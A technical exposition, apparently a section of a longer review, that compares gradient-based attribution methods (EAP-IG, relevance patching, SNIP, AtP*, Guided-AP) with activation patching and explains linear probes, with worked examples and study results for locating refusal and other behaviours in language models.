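$$(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{\partial m}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}\bigg|_{x'+\frac{k}{T}(x-x')}.$$

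EAP-IG uses five steps, so it needs five backward passes per pair where EAP needs one. KL divergence becomes usable as a metric because most of the blends lie away from the original prompt. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with those from activation patching, but they did not rank the full set of edges better than EAP's scores did.

Another version blends the activations instead of the inputs, which requires a separate path for each layer. With 32 layers and five steps, that is 160 backward passes per pair. The extra computation brought little benefit in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that scores how well the selected parts reproduce a model's behavior. The version that blends inputs did at least as well on ten of eleven combinations of model and task, and beat plain EAP on all eleven.

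### Relevance propagation and relevance patching

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes a different approach and changes the backward pass itself. It begins with the value of the metric, divides it among the activations that produced it, then divides each share among the activations one layer further down, and so on, following rules meant to conserve the total. Each activation $a_i$ receives a relevance

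$$R_i=a_i\,\rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is its propagation coefficient. For linear layers, the simplest rule makes $\rho_i$ the ordinary gradient, and the relevance is then gradient times activation. The rules depart from the gradient at the nonlinear parts of the model.

One such part is the product of two activations in the MLP blocks of most recent models. If the activations are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Gradient times activation assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12, so LRP halves both to 3. Another is the rescaling of the residual stream before the model computes logits. Doubling the final residual vector leaves the logits essentially unchanged, so gradient times activation, summed over the whole vector, is about zero. LRP avoids this by treating the rescaling factor as a constant. It also treats attention weights as constants and replaces each activation function with multiplication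 by the ratio of its output to its input.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine these rules with attribution patching. Their relevance patching score is

$$(a'-a)\cdot\rho,$$

with $\rho$ computed in the run that would receive the patch. It has the same inputs, cost and intended counterfactual as attribution patching, and for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large it raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. But holding attention weights constant has a price: a component that matters only because it changes where later heads attend gets a score of zero.

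EAP-IG and relevance patching both approximate activation patching, but they often select different components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran both methods on five models and six tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. The two sets of component scores had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36, and the components the two methods selected for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23. The components EAP-IG selected for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Part of the disagreement between the methods may come from the direction of the patch, since Li and Subramani computed relevance patching in the corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages over the path between the clean and corrupted runs.

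Most such disagreements seem to arise in MLP blocks, which made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of EAP-IG's selections in the two Gemma-2 models. Arora and colleagues trained a ranking of components by gradient descent. They found that the weaker gradient scores differed from this ranking on MLP blocks but not on attention heads, and that single-component patching largely matched the ranking.

### Scoring weights

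SNIP scores individual weights. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, give each weight $w_j$ a switch $c_j$, so that the network uses $c_jw_j$ in place of $w_j$. Measuring the loss with each switch off in turn would take a run per weight. They use the derivative with respect to the switch instead, which a single forward and backward pass gives for all weights at once:

$$s_j=\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1}=\left|w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right|.$$

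*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the second form of the score, the counterpart of gradient times activation. The score estimates the absolute change in loss from setting one weight to zero. Lee and colleagues also divide each score by the sum of the scores for all weights, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Lee and colleagues, who designed SNIP for pruning networks before training, warn against confusing its score with the plain weight gradient. The gradient describes the effect of adding a small amount to a weight, whereas the score describes the effect of shrinking the weight by a small fraction. The score is the absolute value of the weight times its derivative, so a weight of 0.01 with a derivative of 10 scores 0.1, while a weight of 2 with a derivative of only 0.2 scores 0.4. To estimate the effect of zeroing a whole row, a researcher should add up the signed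 products before taking the absolute value. Two weights with products of 0.3 and −0.3 cancel to first order, but their SNIP scores add up to 0.6. Others have since used SNIP to search for the weights behind refusal.

The table shows how much compute each score needs for 256 contrast pairs. Here $g$ is the gradient and $\bar g$ is its average over five blends. Scores that need only one prompt per pair use the harmful one.

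| Score | Formula | Intervention it estimates | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | $\lVert g\rVert$ | None | 256 | 256 |
| Gradient times activation | $a\cdot g$ | Setting the activation to zero | 256 | 256 |
| Attribution patching | $(a'-a)\cdot g$ | Activation patching | 512 | 256 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | $(a'-a)\cdot\bar g$ | Activation patching | 1,536 | 1,280 |
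| Relevance patching | $(a'-a)\cdot\rho$ | Activation patching | 512 | 256 |
| SNIP | $\lvert wg\rvert$ | Setting one weight to zero | 256 | 256 |

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, attribution patching takes the equivalent of 1,024 forward passes, about 1/260 of the compute needed to patch all 1,056 components. None of the totals in the table depends on the number of components, so the saving grows when the model is divided into smaller units. The models in Li and Subramani's main comparison have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each, and scoring all of them takes the same number of passes as scoring the heads.

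### Gradients of two redundant components

For the redundant components A and B, with $y=1-(1-a)(1-b)$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$. Each component's gradient is therefore 0 in the refusing run and 1 in the neutral run.

These gradients match single-component patching exactly, because $y$ is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. A researcher who checked attribution patching against activation patching in the refusing run would find no error, yet would rule out the only two components that produce refusal. The match confirms that the gradient predicts the effect of changing one component, but it is no evidence that the location is right, because neither method measures the effect of changing both components together.

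Integrated gradients gives a different answer because it averages the gradient along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On that path, both activations equal $t$ and the gradient for each component is $1-t$, so each component scores 1/2. The two scores add up to the joint effect of 1, but neither equals a patching effect, which is 0 in one direction and 1 in the other. If refusal needed both components, so that $y=ab$, each gradient would be $t$ and each component would again score 1/2. Integrated gradients therefore recovers the joint effect in both cases but doesn't distinguish a backup from a component that refusal requires.

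The number of steps and their placement also affect the result. With five steps, Hanna and colleagues' formula samples the path at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which gives each redundant component 0.4. Li and Subramani's version starts at 0 and stops at 0.8, which gives 0.6. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering refusal, uses the midpoint of each step, which gives exactly 0.5 here. All three methods take the same amount of computation, but doubling the number of steps generally cuts the midpoint rule's error to about a quarter and the error of the other two only to about half.

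Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give different results for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. If a network computes $a+b-ab$, LRP gives components $a$ and $b$ a relevance of 1/2 each in the refusing run, because it halves the relevance that passes through the product $ab$. A network that computes $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ has identical outputs, but LRP gives both components 0 and assigns all the relevance to the constant 1.

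### Ye's comparison of gradient magnitude with ablation

Ye tested gradient magnitude against ablation in transformers small enough to ablate every part. Each had four layers, with four heads and one MLP block per layer, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained them from scratch to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven, choosing a length at which the model was neither failing nor nearly perfect. Ye ranked the components twice, once by gradient magnitude and once by how much accuracy the model lost when mean ablation removed each one. Nine training runs with different random seeds were usable for reversal, and ten for sorting.

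Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a "hidden hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. To check the labels, Ye also removed the top two components of each kind together.

| Result | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Spearman correlation, mean ablation | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Lowest and highest seed | 0.59, 0.82 | −0.18, 0.64 |
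| Mean Spearman correlation, zero ablation | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy lost without the top two bloats | 10.1 points | 25.4 points |
| Accuracy lost without the top two heroes | 36.4 points | 13.9 points |

Gradient magnitude tracked the effect of ablating single components fairly well on reversal but poorly on sorting, where the relationship was slightly negative in one seed. Using zero instead of the mean as the baseline made little difference, so that choice doesn't explain the result.

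On sorting, removing one bloat at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while removing a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that ratio uses the average single loss, and the joint loss should be compared with the sum of the single losses. Ye counted 35 bloats among the attention heads of the ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model. If the joint ablation removed about that many, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be roughly four times as large.

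That is still good evidence of redundancy in some of the models. In one, removing a single bloat slightly raised accuracy on average, while removing them all lowered it from 73 percent to zero. In another, removing a single bloat lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and removing them all lowered it by only 14, which is less than the sum of the single losses for two or more bloats. The joint losses are more informative than the single losses, which are small partly because Ye's definition selects components that rank low under single ablation.

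The joint removals in the table's bottom two rows make gradients harder to judge. On sorting, where gradients correlated poorly with single ablation, removing the two leading high-gradient bloats did more damage than removing the two leading heroes. If joint removal is the reference, the pair with larger gradients was the more important one on sorting but the less important one on reversal, where gradients correlated strongly with single ablation. The losses varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for the sorting bloats, so the order of the two averages on sorting is uncertain.

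Ye suggests that redundant components all receive a strong gradient although none is indispensable. But the redundant components in the example with A and B have no gradient at all in the refusing run, so redundancy alone can't explain why the bloats rank high. In addition, the gradient measures how the training loss responds to changes in weights, while the ablation measures how exact-match accuracy responds to replaced activations. A low correlation between them is therefore weak evidence about attribution patching.

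These are toy tasks, and Ye leaves pretrained language models to future work. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, studied pretrained models by bypassing one layer at a time and recording the increase in loss. They describe the gradient as a local slope and the bypass as a large change, and expect the two to disagree in general. But in transformers, gradient scores agreed more with the increase in loss from bypassing each layer than with how much fine-tuning changed it.

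Depth may explain the difference from Ye's sorting result. In the pretrained transformers, bypassing early layers did the most damage, and the average squared gradient tended to be high in the layers where bypassing did more damage. In Ye's sorting models, gradients were also larger in the early layers, but the heroes were concentrated in the last one. If a gradient ranking mostly favors early layers, it will agree with ablation only when the indispensable layers come early.

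## How far attribution patching departs from activation patching

Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate as a component's activation moves from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. If the rate varies, the estimate is wrong, and a researcher who ranks components by it may drop an important one or get the sign of its effect wrong. Several studies have measured how often this happens, almost always on tasks other than refusal, honesty or preferences.

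### The error as a Taylor expansion

Let $a$ be a component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and $a+\delta$ its activation in the other run. The true effect of the patch is

$$m(a+\delta)-m(a)=g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+r.$$

The first term, the gradient times the change, is the attribution-patching estimate. The second term uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, to account for curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The remainder $r$ contains all terms of third order and higher. For small changes, halving $\delta$ halves the first term, cuts the second to a quarter and the remainder to about an eighth. But the two prompts determine the size of $\delta$, and it is often large.

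Attention gives a simple example. A head scores each earlier position by comparing a vector there, the key, with a vector at the current position, the query. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that changing a single key moves its weight along a sigmoid curve, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the score $z$ is 6 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one, and the metric is the weight.

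| Calculation | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Exact | −0.995 |
| Gradient term alone | −0.030 |
| Gradient and curvature terms, in one step | −0.206 |
| Gradient and curvature terms, in six steps of −2 | −1.000 |
| Twelve gradients at the midpoints of steps of −1 | −0.995 |

At a score of 6 the curve is almost flat. Its slope is 0.0025, and multiplying by −12 gives −0.030. The curvature term adds −0.177, leaving a remainder of about −0.79. Six steps work much better because each one uses the gradient and curvature at its own starting point. Their accuracy is partly luck, because the step from 0 to −2 overshoots by 0.12 and the other five fall short by a total of 0.11. Using twelve gradients without curvature terms takes the same number of backward passes and gives a more accurate estimate.

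### Where the estimate fails

The example shows saturation, the first of two failures that Kramár and colleagues found. When the patched component is a query or a key, their improved method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from the weights onward. If the refusal metric has a derivative of 2 with respect to the weight in the example, the estimate becomes −1.99 instead of −0.06. Applying this correction to every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

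The other failure is cancellation, which happens when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other. Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the refusal metric directly and subtracts 1.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. In a 32-layer model, the pass that blocks the later layer gives a score of 2.0 and the other 31 give 0.02, so the average is about 0.08. That is still too low, but the component now ranks higher. Kramár and colleagues found that this step helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

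Curvature can also arise further downstream. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that this is the main source of error. If a neuron has input $z$ and output $u=\varphi(z)$, and the rest of the network turns $u$ into the metric $F(u)$, then

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2}=F''(u)\,\varphi'(z)^2+F'(u)\,\varphi''(z).$$

The first term comes from the later layers and the second from the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as $\varphi''(z)$ and almost uncorrelated with it. They also found that a correction based on $\varphi''(z)$ alone produced errors above 750 percent.

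This comparison is unfair to local corrections, because their stated correction leaves out the factor $F'(u)$. Their measurements also suggest that the activation function causes much of the error for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35 percent when they took the gradient at a neuron's input and 4 percent when they took it at the output, and only the activation function lies between those two points. Kramár and colleagues note that patching a neuron has the same effect at either point, so a researcher can avoid most of this error simply by taking the gradient at the output. The argument for downstream curvature is stronger for attention heads, whose outputs enter the residual stream without passing through an activation function.

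### Errors on the heads that matter most

Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the name-tracking task, the model completes sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. In the number task, it is given the year a war began, such as 1732, and has to complete the sentence with a later year for the war's end. In the factual task, it completes statements of fact, such as the location of a landmark. They used the log-probability of the correct next token as the metric for all three tasks. They created the second prompt by swapping names in the first task and replacing one token with a random one in the other two.

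The main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of effects across all heads. The table also gives the share of those five heads that attribution patching ranks in its own top five, averaged over prompts, and Kendall's correlation. Kendall's correlation is the fraction of head pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the fraction they put in opposite orders.

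| Model and task | Top-five error | After one curvature correction | After five smaller corrections | Top-five heads shared | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 17% | 9% | 7% | 87% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 small, numbers | 44% | 34% | 23% | 70% | 0.69 |
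| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 47% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 50% | 49% | 46% | not reported |

Attribution patching estimates the typical head much more accurately than these top five, with a median error between 4 and 7 percent in the four models for which Zhang and Wang report it. The correlation across all heads can therefore be good even when the estimates for the top heads are far off. Gemma-2-2B has the highest Kendall correlation on facts. The two methods order 86 percent of its head pairs the same way, but on an average prompt they agree on fewer than half of the top five heads.

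Such an error affects head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11), which detects repeated names. By activation patching, the head has an effect of 0.77 and ranks 7th of 144. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.17 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would discard it. The curvature correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

Curvature probably doesn't explain all of the top-five error. When only one head's activation moves, integrated gradients should approach the patching effect as the number of steps grows. But for names in Pythia-410M, the error was 17 percent with ten steps and 18 percent with 35. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, ten steps left an error of 41 percent, the same as with five curvature corrections. An error that more steps don't reduce may have another source, such as the reference and the estimate changing different activations.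 Zhang and Wang don't identify the cause, so the large errors on factual prompts are weak evidence about the Taylor approximation.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang divide the curvature term by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\left|\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta\right|}{\left|g\cdot\delta\right|}.$$

A high score means that the estimate is unreliable. L4H11 scores 1.32, and the sigmoid example scores about 6. In a test on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, an estimate counted as bad if it was off by more than 50 percent. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were bad (precision).

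The threshold flagged 40 percent of all components. Out of 1,000 components, it would flag 400, of which 144 would be bad, and miss about 18 bad ones among the other 600. Most flags are false alarms, but the threshold is still useful for deciding what to patch.

A low $\tilde R$ doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either, because the formula ignores the remainder. On the sigmoid curve, moving the attention score from 0 to −6 changes the weight by −0.50, but the gradient term gives −1.50. The curvature at 0 is zero, so $\tilde R$ is also zero, even though the estimate is three times the actual change.

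### Agreement in other studies

Older and newer studies report very different levels of agreement, partly because agreement depends on the type of component. In the most recent comparison, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the written instructions given to two models that control a robot arm and measured the error in the predicted movement.

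| Study | Model | Task | Component | Agreement with activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues, 2023 | Small attention-only model | Argument names in Python documentation | Edges | $R^2$ = 0.27 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2025 | Eight models, 70 million to 7 billion parameters | Names | Attention outputs | Pearson 0.40 to 0.98 |
| Same | Same | Names | MLP outputs | Pearson 0.01 to 0.91 |
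| Same | Same | Names | Residual stream | Pearson 0.23 to 0.75 |
| Zhang and Wang, 2026 | Four models, 124 million to 8 billion parameters | Names, numbers, facts | Attention heads | Kendall 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026 | GR00T N1.7 | Robot instructions | Attention outputs of selected layers | Pearson 0.95 |
| Same | π0.5 | Robot instructions | Same | Pearson 0.09, not significant |

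These coefficients can't be compared directly. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.52, and Kendall values are usually lower than Pearson or Spearman values for the same data. Syed and colleagues also report a best-fit line with a slope of 0.53, from which they infer that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a correlation of 0.52 would produce nearly that slope even if both sets of scores had the same spread, so the slope mostly reflects scatter. Their better evidence for overestimation comes from a handful of outlying edges, where they traced the metric along the whole path and found that it changes quickly at first and then levels off.

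Attention outputs are the easiest to estimate. In six of the eight models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, the correlation for attention outputs was at least 0.88, but it was only 0.46 in GPT-2 Large and 0.40 in Qwen2-7B. For MLP outputs, it reached 0.9 only in Gemma-2-2B. A correlation measured on attention heads is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would find MLP blocks or neurons.

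Results from one model also don't carry over to the next. In π0.5, reversing a direction such as "left" produced a strongly negative activation patching effect at four layers, where attribution patching had predicted effects near zero or slightly positive. Leaving out the direction changes raised the Spearman correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, which was still not significant. Wulff and Cangelosi patched only layers that attribution patching had already selected, so the high correlation for GR00T doesn't show that attribution patching would find every important layer.

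### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Passes for one prompt pair | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AtP\* | Attribution patching, plus under two forward passes and one backward pass per layer | Effect of patching one component |
| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | One forward and one backward pass per step and component | The same, nearly exact with enough steps |
| EAP-IG, five steps | Six forward and five backward | Each edge's share of a joint change |
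| Relevance patching | Two forward and one backward | Effect of patching one component |
| Curvature correction | About three times the compute of attribution patching if computed for all components together | One component's effect, or a share of the joint effect |
| Guided-AP | Attribution patching, plus a chosen number of exact patches | Effect of patching one component |

Relevance patching offers the best trade-off between accuracy and compute. In the eight models, its correlation with activation patching was between 0.62 and 0.99 for MLP outputs and between 0.55 and 0.97 for the residual stream. For attention outputs, its correlation was higher than attribution patching's in GPT-2 Large (0.97 versus 0.46) and Qwen2-7B (0.57 versus 0.40). The two methods differed little in the other six models, and relevance patching did slightly worse in GPT-2 small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did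 not use the optional rule of holding attention weights constant in these tests, so the results don't show how it would affect accuracy. All the lowest values come from Qwen2-7B, the largest model and the closest in size to those in refusal research.

Integrated gradients for one component at a time is useful only as a check, because it takes more compute than activation patching. With ten steps, the heads of Llama-3.1-8B need 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Activation patching needs 1,024 forward passes for the same heads.

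The cost of the curvature correction depends on how researchers compute it. They never need the whole Hessian, because differentiating $g\cdot\delta$ once more gives the product $H\delta$ directly. Zhang and Wang describe doing this for all components together, which took 2.2 seconds per prompt in Pythia-410M against 0.8 for attribution patching. But when every component changes at once, component $i$ receives

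$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j,$$

which includes its interactions with all the others. For the two redundant components in the earlier example, this gives each a score of −1/2 in the refusing run, while patching either one alone has an effect of 0. Isolating one component's curvature requires a separate calculation with two backward passes, more compute than the single forward pass an exact patch needs.

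A single correction can also overshoot when the change is large, as it does for names in Pythia-410M. Splitting the change into $K$ steps reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

Patching some components exactly can improve the estimates for the others. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that most errors on a single prompt have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a sample of components from across the range of estimates, takes the median error, and adds it to every estimate it has not checked. If the sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.40, the correction is −0.02. The mean would be 0.06, which has the wrong sign for four of the five. Guided-AP uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

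With 256 patches per layer, Guided-AP lowered the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 percent, compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14 to 18 percent. The sample has to be representative, because when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so Guided-AP is more useful for measuring the size of each effect than for identifying the most important neurons.

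Attribution patching's error for a component also tends to recur across prompts of the same task. On factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75 to 79 percent in two Qwen models, but on prompts involving names, the same method increased the error by 52 percent in one of the models. A correction learned on one set of refusal prompts would therefore need checking before use on another.

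### Better circuits with worse component scores

Many studies judge a scoring method by the circuit it selects, the set of components or edges that together reproduce the behavior. A method can do well on that test and still be bad at predicting the effects of individual patches.

The redundant components A and B show why. In the refusing run, patching either one alone has no effect, so an accurate single-patch score is 0 for both, and a circuit chosen by that score leaves them out. Integrated gradients gives each a score of 1/2, which is wrong as an estimate of either single effect, but a circuit chosen by these scores includes both components and works.

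Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, designed their method, GIM, for this situation. They show that redundancy arises inside attention itself. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens, which carry the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If a researcher suppresses the first token's score, the softmax shifts all the weight to the second token and the output stays at 1. Only suppressing both changes it. With $s_j$ for a token's weight and $g_j$ for the metric's derivative with respect to that weight, the gradient of its score is

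$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k(g_j-g_k).$$

The third token has no weight, and the two important tokens have equal derivatives, so the gradient is zero for both. GIM recomputes the softmax with a flatter distribution during the backward pass, which gives the third token some weight and keeps the gradient from vanishing. Like relevance propagation, GIM also treats the rescaling factor as a constant and halves the gradient at products.

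With these changes, Edin and colleagues report the best results on the circuit benchmark MIB. Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with the results of single-head patching. They found that GIM was more accurate than attribution patching for the typical head, but its top-five error was significantly higher on nearly every task. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error over all heads from 4.4 to 2.6 percent but raised the top-five error from 69 to 75 percent.

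Accuracy on single components and accuracy on circuits sometimes improve together. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction, computed separately for each edge, beat EAP and EAP-IG on MIB's two measures in five of six settings. In the sixth, the names task in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG scored 3.29 on the measure of how much behavior the selected edges recover, against 2.15 for the five-step correction. Single-component accuracy is the relevant test for a claim that one head is necessary for refusal, while the circuit test is more relevant to a claim that a set of heads carries refusal. Researchers making the second claim still have to patch or ablate the whole set.

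### Applying these figures to refusal, honesty and preferences

The accuracy tests above covered names, numbers, facts, grammar, documentation and robot instructions. None used a refusal, honesty or preference metric. Nguyen and colleagues apply attribution patching to refusal, but only within the five layers where activation patching had already shown the largest effects.

The nearest comparison for preferences is *reward-lens* (2026), which studies two reward models, networks that score replies for preference training. It ranks 64 attention and MLP blocks by their direct contribution to the score and again by activation patching. The mean Spearman correlation between the rankings was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, with only three pairs of replies per model. Direct contributions leave out a block's effects through later layers, so early blocks rank low even if the rest of the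 network depends on them. The result is a good reason to distrust direct contributions, but it is not evidence about attribution patching because neither ranking uses gradients.

The choice of metric may matter less than the size of the change between prompts. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 39 percent with a logit difference, the usual refusal metric, and 41 percent with the log-probability. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7 percent when one random token differed and 16 percent when the replacement activations came from an unrelated prompt. Harmful and harmless prompts that differ in many words are probably closer to the unrelated prompts. Chat models also assign very high probability to refusing clearly harmful requests, which makes saturation more likely. The backup components found in refusal studies would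 make even an exact single-component score misleading.

A researcher can measure the error on refusal directly. In a model with 1,056 heads and MLP blocks, patching the 50 with the highest estimates and 50 random others takes 100 runs per contrast pair, less than a tenth of a full sweep. Patching the top 50 would reveal false positives. Patching the random 50 would show how large the typical error is and whether the errors share a sign, but could easily miss a single head like L4H11. To limit that risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components together and put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

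## Reading behavior with probes

Gradients, patching and ablation all describe how a model's output changes when something inside the model changes. A probe only reads recorded activations, so testing whether the model uses what the probe reads requires an intervention.

### Training and scoring a probe

To build a refusal probe, a researcher runs the model on perhaps 1,000 prompts and records the residual stream after one layer at the last token of each prompt. Each recording gets the label 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered. A linear probe converts an activation $h$ into a probability of refusal,

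$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid curve. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularization). The vector $w$ is the probe's direction. The researcher repeats this for every layer and scores each probe on prompts it wasn't trained on.

Accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If the model answers 90 percent of the prompts, a probe that always predicts "answered" is 90 percent accurate. Many papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random refused prompt higher than a random answered one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

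A high score can also come from the probe's own capacity to learn. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this effect with a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

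The control also changed which layer looked best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there for reasons unrelated to grammar.

Probes on current models need controls for the shortcuts they could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning produce a successful patch. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles labels among activations at the same position, so position alone gives the probes no advantage over it. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average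 of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A refusal probe can score well by detecting the wording of the prompts instead of refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, trained a probe to distinguish correct refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, such as translating a sentence about chlorine gas. The probe was nearly perfect from layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, before the model had done much computation. They suspect that it detected differences in vocabulary, since the two groups of prompts came from different datasets.

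### Fitted classifiers and differences of means

The simplest direction requires no training. A researcher averages the activations on refused prompts, averages those on answered prompts, and subtracts. This is how most studies compute the refusal direction. A fitted classifier also takes into account how much activations vary within each group. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the two averages, $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix within the groups and $I$ for the identity matrix, a standard family of directions is

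$$w_\lambda=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses such a family to compare the two approaches. At $\lambda=0$ the formula gives the classic linear discriminant, which has the highest possible AUROC if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns toward the difference of means.

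Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates. The group averages differ by 2 on the first, which has a variance of 4, and by 0.1 on the second, which has a variance of 0.01.

| $\lambda$ | Weights | Angle to the difference of means | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 10.0) | 84° | 0.84 |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.10) | 11° | 0.76 |
| Very large | Proportional to (2, 0.1) | 0° | 0.76 |

The best classifier points almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the difference between the classes is tiny but consistent. Moving an activation one unit along the classifier's direction changes the first coordinate by only 0.05, so the move has little effect if later layers respond only to that coordinate. The difference of means is a less accurate classifier but works much better as an intervention.

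In practice, the directions found by logistic regression and by the difference of means can be close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that their average cosine similarity for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, where 1 means identical directions. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. Qwen's honest and dishonest activations overlapped more, so using a direction other than the difference of means could improve classification more.

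### Turning a probe into an intervention

A researcher can test a probe's direction by erasing it, which is the directional ablation described earlier, or by adding it to the activation:

$$h'=h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert w.$$

Here $w$ has length 1, so $\alpha$ sets the size of the step relative to the activation. Erasing the direction tests whether the behavior depends on it, and adding the direction tests whether more of it produces the behavior. A third option is to patch only the part of the activation along $w$, replacing it with its value from another prompt.

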